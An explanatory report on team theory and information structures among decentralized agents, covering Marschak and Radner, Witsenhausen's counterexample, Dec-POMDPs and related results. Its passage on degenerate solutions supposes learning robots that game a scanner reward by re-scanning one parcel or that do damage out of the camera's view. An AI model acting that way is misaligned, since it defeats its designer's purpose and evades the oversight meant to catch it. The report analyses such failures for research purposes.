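# Information structure and shared rewards among decentralized learning agents

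## What a team with a shared reward is, and what "information structure" means

In economics and control engineering, a team is a group of decision makers who share one objective but have different information. Their problem is hard because each must act on a partial view of the situation, while the right action for one often depends on what another has seen and will do. The generators on a power grid form a team, and so do several AI agents that a developer trains on a single score, the *shared reward*. These agents learn their behavior by trial and error, and what each one observes strongly influences whether they end up cooperating as the developer intended or settle on something worse.

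### From the economics of teams to a formal model

The theory of teams began with the economist Jacob Marschak. His *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) singled out the team as a particularly simple form of organization, and so as a first step toward a scientific treatment of organizations in general. Marschak and Roy Radner later wrote a book, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In a dictionary entry on teams, Radner (2018) describes members who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. The theorist then has to work out who should decide what and know what, and which decision rules are best given that allocation. Radner places team theory between the theory of a single person deciding under uncertainty, who has nobody to coordinate with, and game theory, in which the players may want different things.

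Common beliefs are a strong assumption. Mahajan and Yüksel's tutorial slides, *Team Decision Theory*, require the members to agree on the possible events, the probability model and the available actions and policies. With that agreement, someone can compute the best plan for the whole team in advance and give each member its part. Learning agents start without this agreement, and *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical team theory largely leaves aside how a team could learn its policies. The common interest is also an assumption. In *Incentives in Teams*, the payoff function may reflect the goals of the organization's head, which leaves open whether the other members care about those goals. For AI agents, the developer writes the payoff function, and it may not capture what the developer wants.

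In the 1970s the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen gave team problems a very general form, the *intrinsic model*. Saldi and Yüksel (2022), in *Geometry of information structures, strategic measures and associated stochastic control topologies*, set it out for teams that act in a predetermined order. In plain words, the model consists of:

- a set of possible states of nature, which covers everything uncertain that no member controls, with a probability distribution over them;
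- a number of decision makers, each of whom acts exactly once;
- a set of available actions for each decision maker;
- a body of information for each decision maker, which may depend on the state of nature and on the actions of those who went before.

The last item, taken over all the decision makers, is the *information structure*, which specifies who knows what, and when. Decision maker *i* observes yⁱ = ηⁱ(ω, u¹, …, uⁱ⁻¹), where ω is the state of nature and the u's are earlier actions, and then chooses uⁱ = γⁱ(yⁱ). The function γⁱ is that decision maker's policy, and a joint policy is one such function for each of them. Control theorists usually add a loss to minimize, while machine learning researchers add a reward to maximize, which is the loss with its sign reversed.

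Most real controllers act many times. To fit them to the rule that everyone acts once, Witsenhausen counts a controller as a new decision maker each time it acts, so a thermostat that chooses a setting every hour becomes twenty-four decision makers a day. Memory then becomes part of the information structure, which specifies whether the nine o'clock thermostat has the information that the eight o'clock one had.

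### A division of information that costs nothing

Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, a tutorial from 2012, work with an example small enough to solve by hand. There are three states of nature. Agent 1 chooses up or down, agent 2 chooses left or right, and the pair incurs a common loss:

| State (probability) | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
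|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (0.3) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| State 2 (0.3) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| State 3 (0.4) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Agent 1 observes only whether the state is 1, and agent 2 observes only whether it is 3. They do not communicate. The unique best joint policy is for agent 1 to play up in state 1 and down otherwise, and for agent 2 to play left in state 3 and right otherwise. This produces up-right in state 1, down-right in state 2 and down-left in state 3, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

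Now suppose that both agents could see the state exactly. The smallest entries in the three rows are 0, 1 and 0, so the expected loss would again be 0.3. Dividing the information therefore does not increase the team's expected loss. This is because agent 1's best action is the same in the two states it cannot tell apart, and likewise for agent 2. Whenever some best plan under full information gives every agent the same action in all the states it cannot tell apart, the agents can carry out that plan with their partial views.

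Their observations still help considerably, though. If neither agent saw anything, their best choice would be to play up-left every time, for an expected loss of 1.3. With agent 1's observation alone, the team could reduce the loss to 0.9, and with agent 2's alone, to 0.6. How much one observation helps depends on what the partner sees, and this dependence can be much stronger than it is here. *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a solvable model in which partnerships with the same individual statistics can be either useless or error-free. Similarly, you have to see both of two tossed coins to tell whether they match, because seeing only one doesn't help.

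A *team optimum* is the joint policy with the highest expected shared reward (here, the lowest expected loss) that the information structure allows. A *person-by-person optimum* is a joint policy that no single agent can improve by changing only its own policy. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, call this second condition "member-by-member optimal" and describe it as the noncooperative version of the team's problem. Every team optimum satisfies this condition, but in some problems other joint policies do too. In the table above, each agent has four possible policies, and only the team optimum satisfies the condition among the sixteen combinations.

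Changing one entry is enough to break this. Suppose that up-left in state 2 had a loss of 0 instead of 2 (this variant is not in the tutorial). With full information, the team could now reach an expected loss of 0. With divided information it could not, because agent 1 would have to play up in state 2 and down in state 3, which it cannot tell apart, and agent 2 would have the same problem with states 1 and 2. The team optimum under divided information is still 0.3, so dividing the information now raises the lowest expected loss from 0 to 0.3.

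The variant also has another person-by-person optimum, in which agent 1 always plays up and agent 2 always plays left, whatever they observe. The expected loss is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. Agent 1 can only increase the loss by switching to down, whether in state 1 or in the other two states, and agent 2 can only increase it by switching to right. To reach the team optimum's loss of 0.3, agent 1 has to start playing down outside state 1 at the same time as agent 2 starts playing right outside state 3.

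In a large-scale test with language-model agents, dividing the information did hurt performance. Park and colleagues built decision problems from contracts, company filings, biomedical papers and source code. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that were each necessary and together sufficient for the right answer. In one problem, the answer is a payroll tax, and one of the facts is that a worker called George received $5,012. Across eight models and twelve collections of source material, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were divided among agents, whom a coordinator questioned one at a time, than when a single model had them all. It fell by a further 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source documents.

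The three-state example avoids this problem because each agent makes its own decision and needs only its own observation to do so. In the tax problem, one agent makes a single decision that needs every fact, so the other agents have to pass on the facts they hold. The 22.9-point loss doesn't measure the effect of dividing the facts alone, because the two conditions also differ in how the agents interact and how the final decision is made. Some of the loss is probably also avoidable, since training the agents on the quality of the final decision improved that decision in two experiments.

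### Who can affect what another sees

Control theorists classify information structures by whether one agent's action can change what another observes and, if it can, whether the second agent also has the information the first had when it acted.

An information structure is *static* when no action affects anybody's observation. For example, two bakery branch managers who each order flour based on their own till receipts face a static team problem. The three-state example is also static. Ho and Chu note that the members of a static team may observe and act at different times, as long as no member's action affects another's information.

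Otherwise the structure is *dynamic*. For example, suppose one cook salts a soup, and a second cook tastes it and decides what to add. The second cook's information is the taste, which depends partly on how much salt the first cook added.

In a *classical* structure, each agent knows everything known to those who acted before it. Nurses on successive shifts come close if each reads the complete chart. Mahajan and colleagues treat this as equivalent to centralized control, because ten people who each act once and pass on everything they know are in the same position as one person with a perfect memory who acts ten times.

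A *partially nested* structure requires only that whenever one agent can influence what another observes, the second also knows what the first knew. Suppose the first of the two cooks salts the soup according to an order slip, then passes the pot and the slip to the second, who tastes the soup. A pastry cook works from a different slip in another room. The second cook never sees the pastry slip, so the structure is not classical. It is still partially nested, because the second cook has the first cook's slip and the pastry cook has no effect on the soup. Ho and Chu explain why this condition helps. The team can agree on its decision rules beforehand, so an agent who knows what a predecessor saw can work out what that predecessor did and learns nothing new from observing the action.

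If the slip stays with the first cook, the structure is *nonclassical* because the second cook's observation depends on the first cook's action, but the second cook lacks the information behind it. The second cook can now infer something from the action. A salty soup might mean that the customer asked for salt, or that the first cook added too much by accident. The first cook may even have a reason, apart from flavor, to salt the soup in a way that tells the second what the slip said. This is *signaling*, which means acting to change what another agent can infer, beyond the action's direct effect. Signaling is a large part of what makes nonclassical problems difficult, as Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample showed.

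Every classical structure is also partially nested. Every static structure is too, because the condition applies only when one agent's actions affect what another observes, which never happens in a static structure.

### The same team over time

Machine learning researchers usually describe a team with a different model, the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the present actions. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, lists its components, which two robots in a warehouse can illustrate:

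- the agents (the two robots);
- the states of the world, with a distribution over starting states (where every robot, crate and person is);
- the actions open to each agent (drive, lift, wait);
- the transition function, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions;
- the reward function, one number for the whole team at each step, which depends on the state and the joint action;
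- the observations that each agent can receive (its own camera image);
- the observation function, the probability of each combination of observations given the actions and the state they led to;
- the horizon, or number of steps, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, though researchers typically use only one of the two.

At every step, the agents act simultaneously. Each chooses its action based on its local history, which is the sequence of its own past actions and observations. A solution is again a joint policy, with one rule per agent. Some researchers let an agent react only to its latest observation. Amato warns that such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory, the same point as in the thermostat example.

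The robots' partial views make this problem hard, more than the number of robots does. If every robot could see the full state, the team could treat itself as one agent with a large set of joint actions, find the best policy, and let each robot carry out its own part. They cannot do this when each has only a camera. In Witsenhausen's terms, each robot at each time step is a separate decision maker, and the information structure is typically nonclassical. When one robot moves a crate, it changes what the other's camera will show, but the other robot does not know what the first had seen when it decided to move the crate.

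Communication between agents changes the information structure. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) divides the information an agent has into *common information*, which all the agents have shared so far, and private information, the rest. In its model, the agents choose what to share as well as how to act, and a penalty for sharing counts against the reward. Designers can also fix the sharing in advance. Mahajan and colleagues describe teams that share everything immediately, after a delay of several steps, at regular intervals, or never.

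### Acting, learning and overseeing

The information structure, strictly speaking, covers what the agents can see when they act. People often confuse this with what is available while the agents learn, and with what the designer or overseer can see. The three can differ completely within one system.

Altabaa and Yang (2024), in *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly distinguish the information used for acting from the information used for learning. Their model lets the learning algorithm observe any subset of the system's variables, regardless of what the agents observe when they act. Amato's three families of methods differ in the same respect. Under centralized training and execution, each agent's action can depend on every agent's information during both training and execution. In *centralized training* for decentralized execution, the training algorithm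 may use anything, such as the true state or the other agents' policies, but each agent must later act on its own history. The fully decentralized case has no centralized training phase, and each agent is a *decentralized learner*, which updates its own policy from its own observations, its own actions and the shared reward. A pair of warehouse robots might learn quite different behavior in the second and third cases, even with the same cameras in both.

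The intrinsic model and the Dec-POMDP both take the reward function as given and leave out the overseer who wrote it and what that person can check. But a warehouse manager who sees only the daily count of parcels can check less than one who can watch the robots' movements. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the reward in training depended only on the final decision, but the researchers could also trace which of the necessary facts the agents had brought into the conversation. After training without a coordinator, the agents participated more. The researchers needed the trace to see that this made more of the necessary facts available on one set of financial problems but not on another set, which was held back from training.

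### Four kinds of degenerate solution

A *degenerate solution* is a stable outcome of learning that fails the designer's purpose, whether its reward is low or high. The division into four kinds below is original to this report, and the kinds can overlap.

An *inferior person-by-person optimum* is a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy, even though a better joint policy exists. For example, always playing up-left in the altered table gives a loss of 0.7, although 0.3 is possible.

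An *idle or freeloading member* contributes little while the other agents bring in a reward that the whole team receives. Not every quiet agent is a problem. In the tax problems that Park and colleagues studied, final decisions improved when the researchers withheld messages sent by agents who had been given documents but none of the necessary facts. Idleness is degenerate only where the agent's information or effort would have served the designer's purpose.

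A *convention* is a mutual expectation about behavior that works only because partners also follow it, like driving on the right. Conventions are often useful. Under a *grounded policy*, agents' actions depend on their observations of the situation. In an *ungrounded convention*, that dependence is gone, and the agents coordinate on each other's habits instead. For example, two robots might take turns in an aisle by a fixed rhythm, whether or not a person is standing in it. This may earn a good reward as long as the aisle stays clear.

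The remaining kind is a *high-reward policy that defeats the designer's purpose or oversight*. If a warehouse rewards its robots for every parcel that passes a scanner, two robots could carry one parcel back and forth past the scanner all day, or learn to do damage out of the camera's view. These policies may be optimal for the team under the reward as written. Better coordination would fix up-left in the altered table, but here it would only help the robots scan the same parcel more often.

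## Witsenhausen's counterexample and the cost of a missing observation

In 1968 Witsenhausen published a problem for two controllers that each act once. It showed that a known result for a single controller that remembers everything need not hold for teams. If the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) and the costs are quadratic (they grow with the square of an action or an error), then the single controller's best policy is linear, meaning that it multiplies its best estimate of the state by a fixed number. Witsenhausen kept all three conditions but withheld one observation from the second controller, and found a nonlinear policy that beats every linear one.

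### Two controllers and one missing number

Two workers want to leave a cart at the zero mark of a long track. The cart starts at a random position. The first worker sees exactly where it is but finds it hard to push. The second can push it any distance without effort but sees it only through fog. The first worker goes home before the second arrives and cannot leave a note.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, set out the problem in this form:

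- The starting state X₀ is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
- The first controller observes X₀ and adds U₁ to it, which makes the state X₁ = X₀ + U₁.
- The second controller observes Y = X₁ + N, where N is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.
- The second controller subtracts U₂, which leaves the final state X₂ = X₁ − U₂.

The team wants to minimize

J = k²E[U₁²] + E[X₂²],

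where E stands for the average over all starting states and all noise. The first term is the first controller's effort, and k sets its price. The second term is the squared distance from zero at the end. The second controller's effort is free, so it does not appear.

Because X₂ is the gap between X₁ and U₂, the second controller only has to estimate X₁ from the noisy observation Y. Its best response to any given policy of the first controller is the conditional mean, which is the average of X₁ over the cases that could have produced Y, weighted by how likely each case is given Y. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) derive this as one of two coupled equations for a person-by-person optimum in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*.

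If the second controller could also see X₀, the first could do nothing, the second could subtract X₀, and the cost would be zero for every k and σ. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) proves the same for longer chains in which each controller inherits all the earlier observations. The goal, the noise and the penalty on effort are the same in both versions, so the entire cost of the original problem comes from its information structure.

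That structure is nonclassical because the first controller's action changes Y and the second controller does not observe X₀. If the second controller also observed X₀, the structure would be classical and linear policies would be optimal, as they are in all partially nested teams of this kind by Ho and Chu's theorem. The missing observation also rules out dynamic programming, the standard method for multistage problems, which solves for the last decision first and works backward. What the second controller can infer from Y depends on the first controller's entire policy, including what it would have done in states that did not occur, so the method cannot start with the last decision.

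### The standard case

Researchers usually compare policies at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller moves the state to zero, the expected cost is 0.2² × 5² = 1. If it does nothing, the second controller has to estimate a state with variance 25 from an observation with noise variance 1, and the mean squared error is 25/26, or about 0.9615.

The best linear policy hardly improves on that, with a cost of 0.96. Zhu and Başar show that two linear policies tie for best. In one, the first controller removes about 4% of the state, and in the other it removes about 96%. Linear policies do badly because they can only shrink or stretch the state. If X₁ is Gaussian with variance P, the second controller's error is P/(P + 1), which is still 0.8 when P has fallen from 25 to 4. The first controller has to cancel most of the state before the second controller's error falls much, and by then its control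 cost is nearly as high as if it had cancelled the whole state.

Witsenhausen's policy moves every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5. The second controller then has to distinguish only two positions, ten units apart, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 almost never confuses them. The cost falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the effort of moving the state. Rajesh Bansal and Tamer Başar later reduced this to 0.365 by moving the two points in to about ±3.99, the average distance of the starting state from zero. Policies with more than two levels do even better. Jonathan Lee, Edward Lau and Yu-Chi Ho reached 0.1673 in 2001 by dividing the steps of a staircase-shaped policy into smaller ones. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, reached 0.1669, the lowest cost known at the time. Their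 computer search assumed no shape for the policy in advance, but it also produced a staircase.

| First controller's policy | Effort | Remaining error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the state completely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear policy (the one that removes 4%) | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Two points at ±5 (Witsenhausen) | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
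| Two points at about ±3.99 (Bansal and Başar) | 0.3634 | 0.0016 | 0.3650 |
| Staircase with subdivided steps (Lee, Lau and Ho) | 0.1319 | 0.0354 | 0.1673 |
| Four-step staircase, slightly sloped (Kron and colleagues) | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

Most of these figures come from numerical integration, but you can check the gap between linear and nonlinear policies almost by hand. Zhu and Başar put the two points at ±4 and let the second controller guess the sign. It guesses wrong only if the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in 100,000. A standard bound on the probability of a wrong guess shows that the total cost is below 0.3742.

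Both linear policies with a cost of 0.96 are person-by-person optima. If the second controller multiplies its observation by a fixed number, the first controller faces an ordinary quadratic problem for each starting state, and its best reply is linear. If the first controller's policy is linear, the second controller's best reply, the conditional mean, is also linear. But the controllers could reduce the cost to 0.167 by changing their policies together, like the pair in the previous section who always played up and left.

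### Why rounding the state helps

Under a staircase policy, the first controller moves the state to the nearest of a few values set in advance for both controllers. This carries a much smaller penalty than cancelling the state, because the penalty depends only on how far the state is moved. If the values are far apart compared with the noise, the second controller can nearly always identify the chosen value from its noisy observation. It can then estimate X₁ almost exactly and remove it without penalty.

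The rounding is a form of signaling. The first controller pushes the cart to a position that the second controller can recognize through the fog, and this matters more than bringing the cart closer to zero. At ±5, the cart is on average farther from zero than when it started. The second controller never learns the exact starting position, but it only has to match X₁, and the first controller can choose an X₁ that is easy to match.

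If the values are a distance d apart, the cart is typically anywhere from 0 to d/2 from the nearest one, and the average effort is about k²d²/12. Wider spacing increases this effort, but narrower spacing makes the second controller confuse neighboring values more often. With only two values, the first controller has to move some states a long way, which is why effort accounts for almost all of the total for the two-point policies in the table. The four-step staircase cuts the effort by about two thirds but has a larger error.

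In the best numerical solutions, however, each step of the staircase slopes upward a little, so a state from the right end of a step ends up slightly to the right of a state from the left end. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, explain the slope as a compromise between two extremes. When effort is penalized lightly, the first controller can put the state exactly on an agreed value, and the steps are flat. When effort is penalized heavily, they propose that it should give the state one of a few fixed pushes toward zero, for example one unit to the left if the state is positive and one unit to the right if it is negative. The result is a set of line segments with slope one, because states that receive the same push keep their distances from one another. A sloped staircase lies between these extremes, saving some effort within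 each step but slightly increasing the second controller's error.

### How far linear policies can fall behind

At the standard values, the best linear policy has almost six times the cost of the best staircase. Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai showed in 1999 that other parameter values can make this ratio arbitrarily large. For example, *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) considers k = 0.01 and σ = 500. The best linear policy then has a cost close to 1. Rounding to values about 9.92 apart has a total cost of about 0.00089, roughly 0.00082 from effort and 0.00007 from error, which is less than a thousandth of the linear policy's cost.

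The two costs respond differently to the spread of the starting states. Zhu and Başar prove that as σ grows and k stays fixed, the best linear cost approaches 1, which is also the team's cost if the first controller does nothing. The cost of rounding hardly depends on σ, because a state far out on the track is no farther from its nearest agreed value than a state near the middle. As k shrinks, effort adds less to the total cost, so the team can space the values more widely and the cost of rounding approaches zero. By choosing a small k and then a large enough σ, you can make the ratio of the best linear cost to the cost of rounding as large as you like.

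Rounding might also be far from the best possible policy. To check this, Grover and colleagues derived a lower bound on the cost of any policy. In the example with σ = 500, the bound is 0.00032, so the cost of rounding to evenly spaced values is less than three times the optimum. They found numerically that this ratio is never more than 8 for any k and σ, and they proved that a constant bound of this kind also exists when the state is a vector of any length. A designer who cannot find the best policy can therefore still find one whose cost is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the optimum, a guarantee that no linear policy has.

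One objection is that the problem is hard because of how it measures performance. Michael Rotkowitz showed that linear policies are optimal, and easy to find, if the team instead wants to limit the worst damage that any disturbance could do relative to its size. The control theorist John Doyle then asked whether the original version was relevant. Grover and colleagues reply that the worst-case version assumes the noise and starting state are chosen to do the most harm, and that engineers usually know at least roughly how large the noise can be. They argue that with just a bound on the noise, rounding can again beat linear policies by an arbitrarily large factor, even in the worst case, so its advantage does not depend on Gaussian noise or on averaging.

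Another natural response is to let the controllers communicate. If the first controller can send X₀ over a perfect and immediate channel, linear policies are optimal again. But Nuno Martins showed that a noisy channel is not enough to make them optimal. As Grover and colleagues report, nonlinear policies that ignore such a channel can do better than linear policies that use it, even when the channel is fairly good. A linear message mostly conveys the leading digits of X₀, which the second controller can already estimate from Y, rather than the finer detail it lacks.

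### The exact boundary between linear and nonlinear

For more than fifty years, nobody knew exactly when linear policies are optimal in Witsenhausen's problem. His proof showed that they are not optimal for some values of k and σ. Telsang and colleagues found numerically that linear policies seemed to be best for other values. In October 2026, Lu and Li proved that the boundary is a critical value k_c(σ) for each σ. The best policy is linear and essentially unique when k is at or above k_c(σ), while every optimal policy for the first controller is nonlinear when k is below it.

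When σ is at most 1/2, k_c is zero, so linear policies are optimal at every price of effort. When σ is larger,

k_c(σ) = (2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. This gives a k_c of about 1.57 at σ = 1 and about 1.98 at σ = 5, and it approaches 2 as σ grows. The standard case, with k = 0.2, is far inside the nonlinear region.

The proof depends on what the team does with extremely rare starting states. Suppose it uses the best linear policy, under which the first controller keeps a share α of the state, so that X₁ = αX₀. When X₀ is enormous, effort and error together cost about k²(1 − α)X₀². Now let the controllers agree on an exception. If X₀ is beyond some very distant threshold T, the first controller will move it to one particular point, c times T. If the second controller observes something close to that point, it will assume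 that the exception applies. Two conditions decide whether this pays:

- The move must be cheap enough. Almost all the states beyond T are only just beyond it, so the effort is about k²(c − 1)²T². This is a saving if c is less than 1 + √(1 − α).
- The signal must be distinctive enough. Less extreme states can also produce an observation near cT if the noise is large. They do so much more rarely than the exception occurs only if c is greater than √(α² + 1/σ²).

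If some c satisfies both conditions, the exception reduces the cost, so the linear policy was not optimal. Lu and Li also prove the harder converse, that if no c satisfies both, no policy of any shape beats the linear one. It follows that the linear policy is optimal when σ is at most 1/2. In that case 1/σ is at least 2, so c would have to be greater than 2 for the signal to be distinctive and less than 2 for the move to have a low enough cost.

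Because the argument uses such rare states, the benefit of a nonlinear policy can be tiny near the boundary. Lu and Li also searched for better policies by computer at 192 combinations of k and σ. They found improvements at only 39 of the 106 combinations below the boundary and at none of the 86 above it. In the computations by Kron and colleagues at σ = 5, the steps appeared only once k had fallen to between 0.4 and 0.6. So a linear policy would probably perform almost as well as a nonlinear one at k = 1.5, even though the boundary is at 1.98.

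The theorem also corrects an earlier claim by Zhao and colleagues, who concluded from simulations that linear policies are never optimal when the variance of the starting state is ten times that of the noise. By Lu and Li's formula, linear policies are optimal there once k reaches about 1.95. Simulations are unreliable at such high values of k because the differences in cost are very small.

Lu and Li show that the optimal policies below the boundary are "not tame". Tame functions are a broad class of well-behaved functions that cannot keep oscillating forever. They cover everything you can build in finitely many pieces from polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms, including any staircase with finitely many steps and any neural network of fixed size with the usual activation functions. None of these can be exactly optimal in the nonlinear region. As X₀ grows, the share of the state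 that the first controller keeps, X₁/X₀, continues to move between a lower and a higher limit. If the policy were tame, this share would have to approach a single value.

Witsenhausen proved that a best policy exists, and *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) includes a proof that simple policies with finitely many levels can come as close to the optimal cost as you like, if they have enough levels. Lu and Li's result concerns only writing down the exact optimum, and they expect numerical approximation to remain the practical approach below the boundary. Older accounts that describe the counterexample as simply unsolved are out of date, but the standard case still has no exact description of the best policy.

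### Longer chains

In a chain of three or more controllers, each one in the middle has to interpret what its predecessor did and, with the same action, leave a state that its successor can interpret. Zhu and Başar (November 2026) study such a chain, in which the first controller sees the starting state exactly and each later one sees only a noisy version of the state its predecessor left. To keep the problem manageable, they require every controller except the last to use a linear policy.

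They examine three controllers in detail, with the standard values of σ = 5, noise with variance 1 at both steps, and k = 0.2 for each of the first two controllers. There are three *local minima*, which are policies that no small adjustment can improve:

| Policy | First controller's effort | Second controller's effort | Final error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay: the first two share the work | 0.2416 | 0.1680 | 0.4915 | 0.901 |
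| Cancel: the first does nearly everything | 0.9088 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 | 0.958 |
| Defer: the first two do almost nothing | 0.0024 | 0.0023 | 0.9533 | 0.958 |

The relay is the best linear policy here, but only while the variance of the starting state is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Below that range the cancel policy is best, and above it the defer policy is. The best policy changes abruptly at both thresholds. For instance, the first controller jumps from removing nearly all of the state to removing about half of it. The relay also stops being the best linear policy if the variance of the first noise doubles, or if the team incurs even a small penalty, about a hundredth of the penalty on the final state, for the state that the first controller leaves behind.

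Each of the three local minima persists well outside the range in which it is best. A team that had tuned its policy by small adjustments could therefore stay with the relay after conditions had changed, because further small adjustments would not reveal that a different division of labor had become better.

These comparisons are only between linear signaling policies. A three-member team could do much better by copying the two-member team. The first controller moves the state to one of two points, the second does nothing, and the third works out which point it was, for a total cost of about 0.365. Zhu and Başar's numbers therefore show how linear teams divide up work, but not the lowest cost three controllers could reach. Nobody has yet found how much a middle controller could contribute to a good nonlinear policy.

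### The controlled system as a channel

In Witsenhausen's problem, it isn't obvious in advance what the first controller should communicate, because the useful message is which step of the staircase the state is on, and the team has to invent the staircase first. Signaling is much easier to design when the message is obvious. In *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, Chen and Gündüz (2026) study a leader and a follower who together steer a system toward a target only the leader knows, like two people carrying a sofa when only one knows which room it is for. Both see the system's state perfectly at every step, but they have no separate channel for messages.

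In Chen and Gündüz's scheme, the leader adds a small signal to each of its control actions. The follower knows its own action and the rest of the leader's policy, so it can calculate how the system would have moved without the signal. The difference between that and the actual movement is the leader's signal plus random disturbance. The follower uses this difference to update its estimate of the target, and the leader uses its next action to signal the remaining error. Chen and Gündüz prove that the follower's error shrinks toward zero if the leader's signal stays strong enough.

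The signal disturbs the steering, so the leader has to decide how strong to make it. In simulations of a system with four state variables, the version of the scheme that sent stronger signals early on taught the follower the target sooner than the other version, but it cost more overall because the signals pushed the system off course. With a well-chosen signal strength, the cost was close to what it would have been if the leader could have told the follower the target directly. When the leader steered alone, the cost was typically more than twice as high.

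In a second system, the leader could not steer in every direction by itself. Without communication, the team never reached the target, while with the signaling scheme its cost was again close to that of telling the follower directly. The signaling results rely on a code that the designers gave to both agents, so they do not show that two agents would discover such a code by themselves. A follower that used a different code would mistake the leader's signals for noise.

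### When the same structure does no harm

Linear policies can be optimal under a nonclassical information structure. Lu and Li's boundary provides one example, since the information structure is the same on both sides of it. Bansal and Başar found a more general example in 1987 by changing the team's objective. Başar's review for the problem's fortieth anniversary, *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, presents the two versions side by side.

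In both Witsenhausen's problem and the other version, the first controller sees X₀ and chooses X₁, and the second sees X₁ plus noise and chooses U₂. Witsenhausen's cost is the average of k²(X₁ − X₀)² + (U₂ − X₁)². The other version's cost is the average of k²X₁² + (U₂ − X₀)², which penalizes the first controller for the size of the signal it sends and requires the second to recover X₀ instead of matching X₁. With this cost, linear policies are optimal for every k and σ.

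The proof uses information theory. For a given average size of X₁, the noise limits how much information the first controller can pass to the second, and estimating X₀ to a given accuracy requires a minimum amount of information. Together, these two facts put a lower bound on the cost, and a linear policy reaches it exactly. Intuitively, rounding no longer helps because it discards the details of X₀ to make X₁ easier to recognize. That is useful when the second controller needs only X₁, but here it needs X₀, including those details.

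Başar traces the difference to one term in the cost. Expanding (U₂ − X₁)² produces a term containing the product of the two controllers' choices, so the best choice for one depends directly on the choice of the other. The second version has no such term. Bansal and Başar proved that, for problems like these in which each controller observes and chooses a single number, linear policies are optimal whenever that product is absent. If the controllers handle vectors instead, nonlinear policies can be better even without the product term.

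Başar's review includes another version in which the controllers are opponents. The second still tries to bring the final state close to zero, but the first now tries to drive it far away and is still penalized for its effort. This game has a unique solution, which is linear, and in this respect it is easier than the version with a shared goal. Witsenhausen's problem was hard because the controllers had to choose a code. Opponents have no code to agree on, because they have no reason to make their actions easy to interpret.

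## Which information structures make the best joint policy computable

Witsenhausen's problem has only two decisions, but its best policy is still unknown in the standard case. Some teams with far more decisions can find their best policy by solving a set of linear equations. The difference depends on both the information structure and the shape of the loss, and the oldest positive result holds only when both are favorable.

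### Static teams with a bowl-shaped loss

In 1962 Radner proved that in many static teams, every person-by-person optimum is also a team optimum. As Mahajan and colleagues present the result, the loss in every state of nature must be strictly convex in the agents' actions taken together (shaped like a bowl) and differentiable (without kinks). The result also requires technical conditions that keep the averages finite.

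The argument has four steps:

1. Take any two joint policies and average them, so that each agent's action is halfway between the two that the policies prescribe. In a static team, this doesn't change what anyone observes, so the team's actions are also halfway between in every state. Because the loss is convex, the averaged policy's expected loss is no higher than the average of the other two. The expected loss is therefore bowl-shaped over joint policies too.
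2. At a person-by-person optimum, no agent can reduce the loss by a small change to its own policy, so the slope is zero in each agent's own direction.
3. Without kinks, the slope in any joint direction is the sum of the slopes in the agents' own directions, so it is also zero.
4. A bowl is flat only at the bottom.

Kinks matter because of the third step. Suppose two movers are carrying a table to a wall, and their loss is the gap between their distances from the wall, plus a tenth of the sum of the squared distances. If both are one meter away, neither will step forward alone, because the gap would increase the loss by more than the shorter distance would reduce it. They are therefore stuck, although the loss is convex. If the gap were squared, one mover could gain by stepping forward about 9 cm, the other could then gain by stepping slightly past the first, and by taking turns they would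 approach the wall.

The standard application of Radner's theorem is a static team with linear observations, Gaussian noise and a quadratic loss. If all the other agents use linear policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary estimation problem, and its best reply is linear. So some set of linear policies is person-by-person optimal, and by the theorem it is also the team optimum.

For example, two pump operators want to correct the level of a reservoir, which differs from its target by a random amount x with mean zero and variance 1. Each operator reads a gauge that shows x plus independent noise with variance 1, then subtracts u₁ or u₂ from the level. The loss is (x − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂². If the second operator subtracts a share a of the second reading, the first operator's best reply is to subtract a share (1 − a)/4 of the first. Each share is the best reply to the other only when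 both are 1/5, which gives an expected loss of 0.6. The operators could find this share by taking turns switching to their best reply. Starting from zero, the shares would be 0.25, 0.1875, 0.203 and so on, approaching 0.2. If the operators could pool their readings, the expected loss would be 0.556.

### Undoing a predecessor's influence

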